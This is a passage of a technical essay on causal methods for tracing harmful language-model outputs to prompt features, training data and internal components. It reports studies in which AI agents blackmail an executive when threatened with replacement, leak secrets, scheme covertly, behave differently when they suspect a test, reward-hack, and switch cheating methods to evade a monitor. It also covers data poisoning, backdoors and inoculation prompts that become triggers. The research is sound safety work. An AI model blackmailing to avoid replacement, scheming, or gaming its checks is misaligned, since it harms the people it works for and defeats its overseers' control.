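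The system could reconstruct a headline from its own content and style, but it did poorly when the two came from different headlines. In one test, it combined the content of "West Australians boast about their abundance of lettuce" with the style of a headline about Vietnam lifting Covid restrictions, and produced "Australia unleashes savagery on outdoor vegetarians."

Wibisono and Wang trace the failure to their definition of style. They had told Llama to preserve each headline's grammatical structure, so the system learned that style was mostly sentence structure. The training examples didn't include headlines that shared a style but differed in grammar.

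The method did better on simple reviews of food and drink, where the researchers had written every combination of subject and sentiment and knew which words expressed each. They treated the food or drink as content and the adjectives as style. A classifier using a pure style embedding would have to guess whether a review was about food or drink, and would be right about 50% of the time. Its accuracy was 96% and 97% with two existing style embeddings, and 52% with the researchers' own.

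An investigator who tells a language model to "change the style" of a harmful prompt can't assume that style caused any difference in the output. A narrower feature, such as formality, is easier to define and check.

### A goal conflict and a threat of replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports the best-known factorial experiment on prompt features. Sixteen models each played an email agent called Alex at a fictional company. In the blackmail scenario, Alex could read emails showing that an executive was having an affair. In the espionage scenario, a supposed competitor asked Alex for confidential military blueprints.

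Anthropic switched two features on and off:

- Threat of replacement: emails reveal that the company will replace Alex with a new model later that day. When the threat is off, emails state clearly that it will not.
- Goal conflict: the system prompt gives Alex a goal, usually to serve American interests, and emails show the company moving in another direction. When the conflict is off, Alex has no assigned goal and there is no disagreement.

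The main results for six of the models, from 100 runs per arm, were:

| Model | Blackmail, threat and conflict | Blackmail, threat only | Espionage, conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |

With neither feature, none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked information, once in 100 runs. The two features therefore drove the harmful behavior in these scenarios, but their effects varied by model. Removing the goal conflict eliminated blackmail in GPT-4.1 but lowered the rate by only 10 percentage points in Claude Opus 4.

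The last column can't replace the missing blackmail arm because it measures a different act in a different story. Without the blackmail rate for the conflict alone, we can't calculate the interaction or tell whether the threat was necessary. A rate of zero would mean that almost all of Opus 4's blackmail depended on the threat, whereas a rate of 90% would mean that either the conflict or the threat was enough on its own.

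The two features were also not fully separate. The replacement model had goals opposed to Alex's when both were present, but was a better-performing model with the same priorities as Alex when only the threat was present. The threat therefore changed along with the goal conflict, and either change could explain GPT-4.1's fall from 80% to 0%. Adding an arm in which Alex disagrees with the company but its replacement shares Alex's goal could help separate the two.

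"Goal conflict" also covers many different prompts. Anthropic gave Opus 4 eight different goals in the espionage scenario, each in conflict with the company's. The leak rate ranged from 2%, when the goal was to put ethical principles first, to 84%, when it was to protect individual autonomy.

Other features stayed the same in every blackmail arm, including the affair and the lack of any promising alternative to blackmail. Anthropic had also revised the prompts repeatedly to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4 misbehave. The effects are real for these prompts, but the rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

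In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier tests, including Anthropic's, for using few scenarios and mixing several factors in each. They built 400 scenarios and measured how often agents secretly pursued goals of their own. With neither a long-term goal nor pressure, the rate was 22% to 32%. Pressure, such as a warning that failure would lead to decommissioning, added only 2 to 8 percentage points. A long-term goal raised the rate to between 74% and 81% in four of the models, and adding pressure as well made little further difference.

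Some of that baseline may be false alarms. When Ruan and colleagues compared their AI judge with human graders, the judge caught every case of scheming, but only 83.03% of the runs it flagged were scheming, and its overall accuracy was also 83.03%. Those results can occur together only if the judge flagged every innocent run in that sample.

Their finding that goals matter most is compatible with the 86% blackmail rate that the threat alone produced in Opus 4, because the two experiments used different kinds of goals. Anthropic assigned goals that were harmless in themselves, while Ruan and colleagues assigned goals that come close to asking for the misbehaviour, such as self-preservation or, in one example, making the agent hard to remove.

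The effect of a prompt feature also depends on the model's weights. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. This result may not carry over to other situations, because training on prompts very similar to the evaluation can lower the blackmail rate without improving behaviour on other tests. In Haiku 4.5's system card, which Willison quotes, Anthropic declined to publish full results for these scenarios because the model often remarked that it was being tested.

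### What the model wrote about its situation

Anthropic also asked whether Opus 4 behaved differently when it thought the blackmail scenario was real. It added a notice telling the model to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Over 500 runs, the results were:

| What Opus 4 wrote | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| This is real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| This is an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |

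In the remaining 13.8% of runs, the model didn't commit to either answer.

This comparison is observational because Anthropic didn't control what the model wrote. All 500 runs had the same prompt, and the differences arose from random sampling. In some runs, the model might have happened to examine the emails closely, which led it both to suspect a test and to find a reason against blackmail. The suspicion and the restraint would then have a common cause, and changing one might not affect the other. Anthropic adds that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

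Anthropic did set the notice, however. Even if the model blackmailed the executive in every run where it didn't commit to an answer, the overall rate with the notice was at most 30%. Without the notice it was 86% or 96%, depending on whether there was a goal conflict. The notice seems to have prevented most of the blackmail, although it may have worked by making the model deliberate more as well as by making it suspect a test.

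A smaller comparison weakly suggests the opposite. In a scenario where Gemini 3.1 Pro could sabotage an experiment, Lynch and colleagues found covert sabotage in 7 of the 12 runs in which the model mentioned a possible evaluation and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. With so few runs, the difference could easily be due to chance.

An investigator could test the effect of realism by randomly assigning prompts with more or less convincing details. Writing "this is real" into the model's reasoning would also be an intervention, but it would set only the statement and might not change what the model had inferred about its situation.

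### Swapping the name on a résumé

An auditor can give a language model two versions of a résumé that differ only in the name, whereas nobody can change an employee's race to answer the court's question about discrimination.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models résumés that differed in signals of race and gender. In simple prompts, an instruction to avoid bias could remove the differences in how models treated the candidates. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The effect of these signals therefore depends on the rest of the prompt, and an audit that uses only simple prompts can miss it.

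A name swap isolates the effect of the group membership that the name signals. A person's race may affect a hiring decision through their name, but also through the schools they could attend and the jobs they were offered, which the swap leaves unchanged. A model that ignored names could still disadvantage a group by penalising gaps in employment that are more common in that group.

The rest of the résumé may also reveal the candidate's demographic group. Karvonen and Marks found that models could infer it from details such as the college a candidate attended. Swapping only the name on such a résumé creates conflicting signals, so comparing the two versions may understate the signals' combined effect. The auditor could change the college as well, but that would also change a qualification.

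Names can also suggest a person's age, religion or social class. With only one name per group, an auditor can't tell whether the model responded to race or to something else about the name. Using many names per group, matched as closely as possible on these other associations, reduces the problem.

### A checklist for splitting a prompt

1. Write out the exact text for both settings of each feature, and state whether 0 means deletion, a neutral replacement or the opposite.
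2. Try to write every combination. If one makes no sense, merge the features or define them differently.
3. Keep each feature's wording and position the same in every arm. If the wording has to change, treat the change as another component.
4. Prepare several versions of each setting, so that the result doesn't depend on one name or phrase.
5. Ask readers who don't know the purpose of the test to rate the prompts for length, tone, plausibility and anything else that should have stayed constant.
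6. If a language model did the rewriting, compare rewrites with rewrites, and include the original prompt as an extra arm.
7. Count refusals and invalid answers separately from safe ones.
8. Label any comparison based on what the model wrote as an observation, and keep it apart from the effects of features that someone set.

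## Splitting the training data

An investigator can remove part of a prompt by editing the text, but to remove part of the training data, a developer has to train another model without it or estimate what that model would do. It is also harder to know which data to suspect, because a model can learn a harmful behavior from examples about a different subject.

This happens in emergent misalignment. The term comes from experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models also became more likely to promote anti-human views on unrelated questions (recounted in Tan, Woodruff and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting*, 2025). The data don't have to be harmful. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers that expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became broadly misaligned. Answers that expressed popular tastes had no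 such effect. One proposed explanation is that the examples strengthen a harmful persona that the model learned earlier in training.

In the chest-pain case, bad career advice in the training data might be enough to cause the harmful output, so the developer can't find the responsible examples just by searching for chest pain.

### Retraining without a group of examples

Suppose the developer suspects that one group of examples in the fine-tuning data causes the harmful output. The mixed arm is a model trained from the same starting weights on everything except that group. Because all the examples change the same weights, the developer can't infer how this model would behave from the two existing models, so someone has to train it and ask it the same questions.

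Leaving out part of the data and retraining is practical for a few groups but not for thousands of separate examples. With 5,900 examples, leaving out each one in turn takes 5,900 training runs, and leaving out every pair takes more than 17 million. Removing one example also usually changes the result less than changing the random seed does, so each omission would need many runs rather than one.

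### How influence functions approximate retraining

An influence function estimates the effect of an example without retraining. Imagine that each training example has a weight w, which is normally 1, and that leaving the example out means setting w to 0. The influence of example m is the rate at which some behaviour φ changes as its weight w_m increases:

dφ/dw_m = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*, z_m)

Here θ* stands for the numbers inside the trained model (its parameters), z_m is the example, and ℓ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts that example. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

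- ∇ℓ(θ*, z_m) is the gradient of the loss on this example. It gives the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the model worse at the example. Training pushes them the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
- H⁻¹ converts that push into a movement. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, the other examples hold the parameters in place and they move only a little.
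- ∇φ(θ*) describes how the behaviour responds when the parameters move.

The formula follows from a balance of forces. When training has reached a minimum of the total loss, the pushes from all the examples cancel out. Giving example m slightly more weight adds a small push, and the parameters move until the pushes cancel again:

H · dθ + ∇ℓ(θ*, z_m) · dw_m = 0

Solving for dθ and multiplying by ∇φ(θ*) gives the influence.

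This derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that the change in an example's weight is small. Removing an example is not a small change, and removing a large group is a bigger one. To predict the effect of removing a group, an investigator adds up its members' influences, which also assumes that their effects don't depend on each other.

A toy model shows how the error grows. The model is a single number, trained to be as close as possible to ten examples, so it ends up at their average. If one example is 10 and the other nine are 0, the model settles at 1. The formula gives the 10 an influence of 0.9 and predicts that the model would fall to 0.1 without it, which is close to the true answer of 0. But if five of the examples are 10, the model settles at 5 and each of them has an influence of 0.5. The formula predicts that removing all five would leave the model at 2.5, but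 the true answer is again 0.

Interactions between groups of training examples cause larger errors. As in Cases A and B earlier, adding up the effects of removing each group separately counts the harm twice when both groups are needed to produce it, and misses the harm when either group is enough.

Influence functions require further approximations in practice, because fine-tuning often stops before it reaches a minimum and the Hessian of a large model is far too big to compute exactly. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile or inaccurate in large networks. The scores therefore need checking against real retraining.

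### Retraining on 5,900 pieces of bad advice

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports such a check. The researchers fine-tuned models on 5,900 examples from each of three datasets of wrong advice, about cars, careers and education. Most of the experiments used OLMo 3 7B, an open model. They then asked the model 44 questions, ten times each, and had another model score the answers from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values. Answers that scored below 3 counted as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, fewer than 5% of answers scored that low.

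Few of the questions were related to the training data. In one, a user who had felt pressure in their chest for half an hour asked whether to get help.

To calculate influence, the researchers needed a φ that measured only misalignment. They compared each answer's score with the average for the same question, so that aligned and misaligned answers counted in opposite directions. Otherwise, examples that taught the model to give advice or write in English might have received high influence scores. They approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC.

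They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained. Each condition had 12 runs, which combined four random initialisations with three orderings of the data. For bad career advice, the results were:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | About 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | Almost 55% |

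A smaller dataset also means fewer training steps, but repeating the remaining examples to make up the number barely changed the results.

The scores were more predictive than a simple rating of harmfulness. WildGuard, a model that classifies harmful text, also rated every example. Removing the 20% rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing the 20% rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%.

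The researchers also trained on small parts of the data. A random 5%, or about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than the full set, though the rate ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which 5% they chose. Training on 1% of the data produced little misalignment unless they repeated the examples to match the full number of training steps. With this repetition, the most influential 1% produced most of the usual misalignment, while the least influential 1% produced hardly any.

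It is not clear what makes an example influential. The ten highest-scoring career examples include advice to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. The ten lowest include a suggestion that a software engineer with 14 years' experience take a beginners' course. Influential examples tended to be more wrong and more overconfident, but selecting data by those qualities changed the misalignment rate less than selecting by influence. In OpenAI's experiments with GPT-4o, described earlier, subtly wrong answers by contrast did slightly more harm than more obviously wrong ones, but those experiments compared whole datasets rather than single examples.

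Part of the difference may come from how well an example teaches bad advice. The model gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time after training on only the least influential 20% of examples, compared with about 95% after training on the full set.

### What "the data that caused it" can mean

By the earlier definitions, the most influential fifth of the data is not necessary for the harm, since removing it lowers the rate by only about 5 points, roughly an eighth of the total effect. A random twentieth, or 295 examples, is sufficient. Because there are a great many ways to choose 295 examples, the harm is heavily overdetermined, and no small group should be called the cause.

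The dataset as a whole drives the harmful output. Benign versions of the data have no comparable effect, so a developer can reasonably conclude that the bad advice caused the problem. The developer should replace all of it, because removing only the worst examples would leave most of the harm in place.

Removing the least influential examples raises the misalignment rate, so they seem to lower it when the other examples are present. But training on them alone still produces a misaligned model, so a single score per example can mislead. These examples may have the same kind of effect as the stronger ones, but weaker, so that they cause misalignment on their own and dilute it when mixed with stronger examples.

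The most influential examples also differed between models, even though all the Qwen, Llama and OLMo models in the study became misaligned on the same data. When the researchers filtered OLMo's data using influence scores from other models, removing the most influential examples rather than the least influential generally made less difference than it did with OLMo's own scores.

For the advice about cars, the rankings from most pairs of models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, while some correlations for careers and education were negative. Rankings from two runs of the same model with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement. A company that scores its data on a small open model to save money will get a useful shortlist at best, and should retrain its own model before concluding that anything on the list caused the harmful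 output.

### Finding planted examples

Researchers test many attribution methods by planting bad examples in a clean dataset and checking whether the method finds them. To test their method, RepT, this way, Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 4,750 ordinary examples and 250 harmful ones. One of them, Llama 2 7B, then gave harmful responses to all 1,000 held-out requests, compared with a rate of 0.53% after fine-tuning on clean data.

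RepT describes each training example by the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt and the gradient at the first token of the response, which indicates how that state should change to make the response more likely. It describes the harmful output the same way and ranks the training examples by how similar they are to it.

For Llama 2 7B, an average of 98.8% of the 250 examples that RepT ranked highest were planted. The average was 96.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 99.2% for Llama 3 8B. A random ranking would score 5%, and a standard influence function scored between 10% and 23%. RepT did just as well at finding examples that planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

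This is a weaker test than retraining because the planted examples resemble the harmful output whether or not they caused it. If 50 of the 250 had no effect on the model, a method that correctly ranked them low would score worse. RepT would probably also give high ranks to another 250 harmful examples that the model had never seen, even though they couldn't have caused the output. Influence scores have the same weakness, which is why the retraining experiments matter.

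*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* gives direct evidence that the two tests can disagree. In one experiment, on an even mix of good and bad advice, WildGuard would rate a random bad example as more harmful than a random good one 99.98% of the time, while the influence scores would pick out the bad one only 91.71% of the time. Yet removing the examples with the highest influence scores reduced misalignment slightly more than removing those that WildGuard rated most harmful.

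RepT could still save an investigator a lot of time. On Llama 2 7B it took 0.37 hours, compared with about 20 hours for the influence function. If the developer in the chest-pain case suspected sabotage, it could use RepT to list suspect training examples, then retrain once without them and once without an equally large random selection. The difference between those two models would be evidence of whether the listed examples caused the harmful output.

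### Insecure code for teaching

The effect of an answer in the training data can depend on the request that comes before it. Training on insecure code makes models broadly misaligned when the code follows an ordinary request, but not when the request explains that the code is for teaching. Because the code and the request interact, the code has no single effect for an influence score to estimate.

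Tan and colleagues turned this into a technique called inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leaves it out when people use the model. They first fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. With no added instruction, the model learned both habits. When each example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English but still often used capitals.

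For emergent misalignment, the instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It greatly reduced broad misalignment from insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and the odd tastes described above, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

The instruction probably works by making the bad answers less surprising. If a model already predicts that an evil assistant will write bad code, training on that code doesn't have to change the model's general character. The instruction has to describe the bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that a similar-looking instruction that mentioned writing code but not errors gave no protection. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper by Wichers and colleagues with the same main title, also reports that instructions that draw out more bad behaviour before training prevent more of it afterwards.

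Writing a strong enough instruction can be hard. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often failed to make the original model give bad medical advice, perhaps because the model refused. Its alternative is to train one adapter on known bad examples, freeze it, train a second on the remaining data with the first in place, and then remove the first.

Inoculation does not always remove the harm, either. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model, even though the prompt had not appeared in any training example. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes the same problem for inoculation and for mixing bad data with good. After either method, a model can look safe on ordinary questions but still misbehave on prompts that resemble its training data.

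In the chest-pain case, a test of the bad batch therefore has to include the suspect line in the prompt. If that line resembles the context of the bad examples, the batch could look harmless with every other prompt and still be necessary for the dangerous answer.

### Clean examples that make poisoned ones take effect

Mixing in clean data can also create a problem that neither dataset causes alone. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing any German, for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, which they call poisoned. The fine-tuned copy never answered in German when they asked it ordinary questions that mentioned Michael.

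Next they added 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction to use German. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never when it didn't. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German, so longer training was not the reason.

Another version kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the proportion that were poisoned. German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and there were none when all the lists were poisoned or all were clean.

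Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (Michael), so the German habit could become attached to either. Training favours the task, because it is a much larger feature of the example than a name. An ordinary question about Michael doesn't involve number lists, so the habit doesn't show. Clean examples contain the task without the habit, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The share of the habit that appears when someone mentions Michael is

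L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value of q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists attaching the habit to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 3% on their own and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. With any amount of unrelated data, L stays at 3%.

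The experiments mostly fit this account. German answers disappeared when the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, and also in all nine settings where they removed the names from the training examples. But the account can't explain why Gemma 3 4B, another small model, learned the habit from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data at all.

The same thing can happen with misalignment. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of reward hacking, which means satisfying the grading criterion without doing the task as intended. Each example had an inoculation prompt that asked for this behaviour. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, up from 4.3% before training. When the researchers replaced 80% of the examples with clean ones that had a normal system prompt, the misalignment rate rose to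 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and stayed at 4.5% under the normal one.

A dataset with 194 bad examples did more harm than one with 970. The inoculation prompt had become a trigger because it distinguished the bad examples from the good ones. Each figure averages the highest rates reached during three training runs of a small model, so these figures are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

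An investigator who fine-tunes a model on the suspect batch alone could wrongly rule out a batch that is necessary for the harm. Removing the batch from the full dataset and retraining would show that the harm depends on it. But removing the clean examples would also stop the German answers, and an influence score for either group would depend on how much of the other was present. Blaming the clean lists would be odd, but the retraining results don't distinguish them from the poisoned ones, so an investigator would need to know who was told to answer in German to decide which lists to blame.

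*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to prevent inoculation prompts from becoming broad triggers by giving the clean examples varied prompts as well. Some are neutral, some are unrelated statements, some ask for the opposite behaviour, and some explicitly negate the inoculation prompt.

### Keeping groups of data in separate parameters

Some training methods try to avoid retraining by giving each group of data its own parameters, which someone can later switch off. If switching off a group's parameters had the same effect as never training on its data, a single training run could produce the mixed arms.

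Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, sets aside part of the network for unwanted data. Examples labelled as unwanted update only that part, and the developer deletes that part after training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved the method and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. When retrained on biology, the model needed 350 training steps to catch up with an ordinary model, as did a model that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects. A model that had learned biology and then undergone a standard unlearning procedure needed only 50.

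They also measured how much Spanish knowledge leaked into the rest of the network. In a model trained on English and Spanish stories, they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, so nothing forced what the model learned from it into the reserved part. After they deleted that part, the model performed as well in Spanish as one trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, although its training data had included 144 million unlabelled ones. Most of what it learned from the unlabelled text had apparently gone into the reserved part, which already specialised in Spanish.

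Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several groups of data at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their network has a shared core and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module can be switched on or off, so one training run yields all 16 combinations needed for a factorial experiment on the four groups. At sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, a model with modules switched off performed much like one trained without the corresponding data.

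The method isn't designed to produce an exact match. In the main experiment, the specialised data also updated the shared core about half the time, so switching off the virology module doesn't undo everything the virology papers did. Roland and colleagues compared how well the models predicted text, but two models that predict virology papers equally badly might still respond differently to a user with chest pain.

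Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, report a case where removal clearly differed from never training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of AI agents doing coding tasks. Half of the records involved reward hacking. A fifth of these hacking records were labeled, and training on them updated only a removable adapter. Training on all the other records updated both that adapter and a permanent one.

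After removing the first adapter, Ward and colleagues told the model to hack 99 new tasks, and it hacked none. A model trained only on the honest records hacked about 30%, as did the original model. Training on the hacking records had therefore changed the remaining parameters, and in this test the change made the model less likely to hack. Ward and colleagues point out that ignoring an explicit instruction isn't necessarily desirable. They trained only one model per method, and most of the methods did about equally well when the model wasn't told to hack.

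In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, so leaving out one kind of attempt changes which attempts it makes next. This makes it harder even to define "never trained on that data". Ward and colleagues also trained a model on arithmetic puzzles that it could cheat on in several ways, with a monitor that detected only one of them. When they penalised the detected cheating, the model switched to another method and used it about 26% of the time. When they instead routed the detected cheating into a removable adapter, the model kept using the detectable method during training, and cheating fell almost to zero once they removed the adapter. The model made different attempts under the two procedures, so its training data differed too.

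*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to guaranteeing that deleting a component removes the influence of its training data. Shi and colleagues froze a model trained on public text, and the owner of each private dataset then trained a separate module, called an expert, alongside it. One of these datasets consisted of news articles, which changed only the parameters of the news expert and the numbers that determine when the model uses it. Deleting both therefore leaves exactly the system that training without the news articles would have produced. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same at unrelated tasks.

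An optional last step weakens the guarantee because it adjusts the choice between experts after all of them are in place. If someone later deletes an expert, the settings for the remaining experts may still reflect its presence.

The separation also changes the model under study. A version of FlexOlmo with four datasets averaged 47.8 across a range of benchmarks, while a model trained on all the data together, with about twice the computation, averaged 51.5. More importantly, the experts never learn from each other's data. If one owner had the poisoned number lists and another had the clean ones, neither expert would be trained on the contrast that taught Qwen3-8B to answer Michael in German. FlexOlmo would make the two datasets easy to separate, but it would probably also prevent the harm the investigator wanted to explain.

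None of these methods can split a model after ordinary training. In the chest-pain case, the developer would have to fine-tune a new model and, as with any split, check that it reproduces the old one's behaviour.

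## Splitting the model's internal computation

After training, the weights are fixed, and an investigator can study how one model turns a prompt into a harmful answer. In the chest-pain case, the treatment is now the suspect line, the baseline is the neutral line, and the possible mediators are attention heads and blocks of neurons. Activation patching can produce any mixed arm of this experiment. Interpreting the results is harder because the effect of one part depends on the state of the others.

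### Patching in two directions

Each part M has two mixed arms:

- Restoring: run the model on the baseline prompt, but give M its value from the treated run. The change in the outcome, Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0), is the pure indirect effect.
- Corrupting: run the model on the treatment prompt, but give M its baseline value. The change, Y(1) − Y(1, M(0)), is the total indirect effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call these operations denoising and noising. They call the prompt that produces the behaviour "clean" and the other prompt "corrupted". In a study of harmful output, the "clean" run is therefore the harmful one, and restoring a part brings the harm back.

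Corrupting a part tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, and restoring it tests whether it is sufficient, so the two tests can give opposite results, as in Cases A and B. If a behaviour needs both of two parts of the network, corrupting either one stops it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either part is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one doesn't stop it.

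A part that is sufficient to restore an output may only be passing on what earlier parts computed. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, because the neuron's value already reflects the information the head copied. Researchers would have to corrupt the head to see that it is necessary too.

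### The choice of baseline and outcome

Patching finds the parts that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" to find the parts that deal with the landmark. Comparing the first prompt with its Italian translation would instead find the parts that deal with language. In the chest-pain case, swapping the suspect line for a neutral one won't reveal the parts that recognise a medical question, even if the dangerous answer depends on them.

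Some researchers use random noise as the baseline, which can disrupt more than they intended. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* tested GPT-2 small on sentences that break off after a number and a hyphen, where the next token is a number 88.1% of the time. Feeding noise into one attention head lowered this to 82.5%, but giving the head its activations from a sentence with a different number only lowered it to 88.0%. The researchers suspect that the head helps the model recognise that a number came before the hyphen, information that noise destroys but a different number preserves.

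The choice of outcome measure also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for two possible next words. They point out that raising one word's score by 2 can increase its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its initial probability.

Two parts can interact on one scale but not on another. Suppose each part adds 2 to the log-odds of a dangerous answer, which start at −4. Their effects add up on the log-odds scale, so there is no interaction. But the probability of a dangerous answer is 1.8% with neither part, 11.9% with one and 50% with both, which gives an interaction of 28 percentage points. That interaction isn't evidence that one part changes what the other does, but an investigator who cares about how many users receive bad advice should still measure the rate of dangerous answers.

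### Different names for the same effect

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) calls the effect of restoring a head the "causal indirect effect". Other papers use "natural indirect effect", which has two meanings, as noted at the start.

| Effect | Prompt that the model runs on | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Pure indirect effect, from restoring | Baseline | Natural indirect effect (Pearl); causal indirect effect (*Causality ≠ Invariance*) |
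| Total indirect effect, from corrupting | Treatment | Natural indirect effect (Vaidyanathan and colleagues) |

Even these names depend on which prompt a paper treats as the baseline. Swapping the labels 1 and 0 turns each effect into the other with its sign reversed. The safest way to compare two papers is to check which prompt the model was running on when the researchers inserted the patch.

### Setting a single edge

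Ordinary patching changes what every later part of the model receives from a given part, while path patching changes what only one of them receives. Suppose an attention head H sends its output to two later heads, J and K, and to the final word scores. In an edge-expanded graph, H would have three components, one for each of these connections. All three have the same value in an ordinary run, and path patching sets one of them to its value from another run.

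This is an intervention on the edge-expanded graph, with H as the treatment. Robins and colleagues warned that such components may exist only in theory, but in a network an engineer can create them by sending different values of H to different destinations.

Path patching can separate two structures that look the same under ordinary patching. In one, part A affects the output only through part B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B takes input from A and strengthens or partly cancels its effect. Patching only the direct path from A to the output changes the output in the second structure but not in the first.

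Whether an effect counts as direct depends on what the researchers hold fixed. *Interpretability in the Wild* froze the other attention heads but let the blocks of neurons recompute, so the direct effect it measured for a head includes any effect that passes through later neurons.

Path patching can also test whether an explanation is complete. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* studied how a small two-layer model continues repeated text. For example, GPT-2 predicts "athan" after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". In the standard explanation, a head in the first layer records at each token which token came before it. A head in the second layer then finds what followed the earlier "N" and copies it.

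The researchers kept only the paths named in this explanation and replaced the other inputs to two second-layer heads with inputs from unrelated text. On their scale, 0% means the model does no better than when all inputs to both heads come from unrelated text, and 100% means it matches the original model's prediction error on every token. The standard explanation scored 28.2%. Adding paths for longer matches, for information from other first-layer heads and for a general tendency to repeat earlier words raised the score to 73.5%. If a set of paths passes this test, other sets might pass it too.

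### Interaction and curvature

Every part of a transformer has a bypass, made up of the residual stream and any neighbouring attention heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the total effect of a change in the prompt therefore has three pieces:

total effect = pure indirect effect + pure direct effect + interaction

interaction = Y(1) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0)

The total indirect effect is the pure indirect effect plus the interaction.

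The paper also shows what determines the size of the interaction. Let δ_M be the change in the part's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in its bypass. Then

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here H̄ is a matrix of second derivatives of the outcome, averaged over the states between the four runs. A second derivative measures how a slope changes, so H̄ describes how much changing the bypass alters the part's effect on the outcome.

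Suppose the part contributes a single number m, the bypass contributes a single number b, and the outcome is (m + b)². If both go from 0 to 1, the four runs give 4, 1, 1 and 0, so the interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. The formula gives the same answer, because the second derivative is 2 and both changes are 1. If m goes to 2 instead, the interaction doubles to 4. If the outcome were simply m + b, there would be no interaction.

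The interaction is therefore small when the two prompts are very similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by each indirect effect and calculated the correlation between the two rankings:

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a verb to its subject | One word is singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
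| Naming who receives something | The names swap places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Naming who receives something | New names, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Naming who receives something | New names, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
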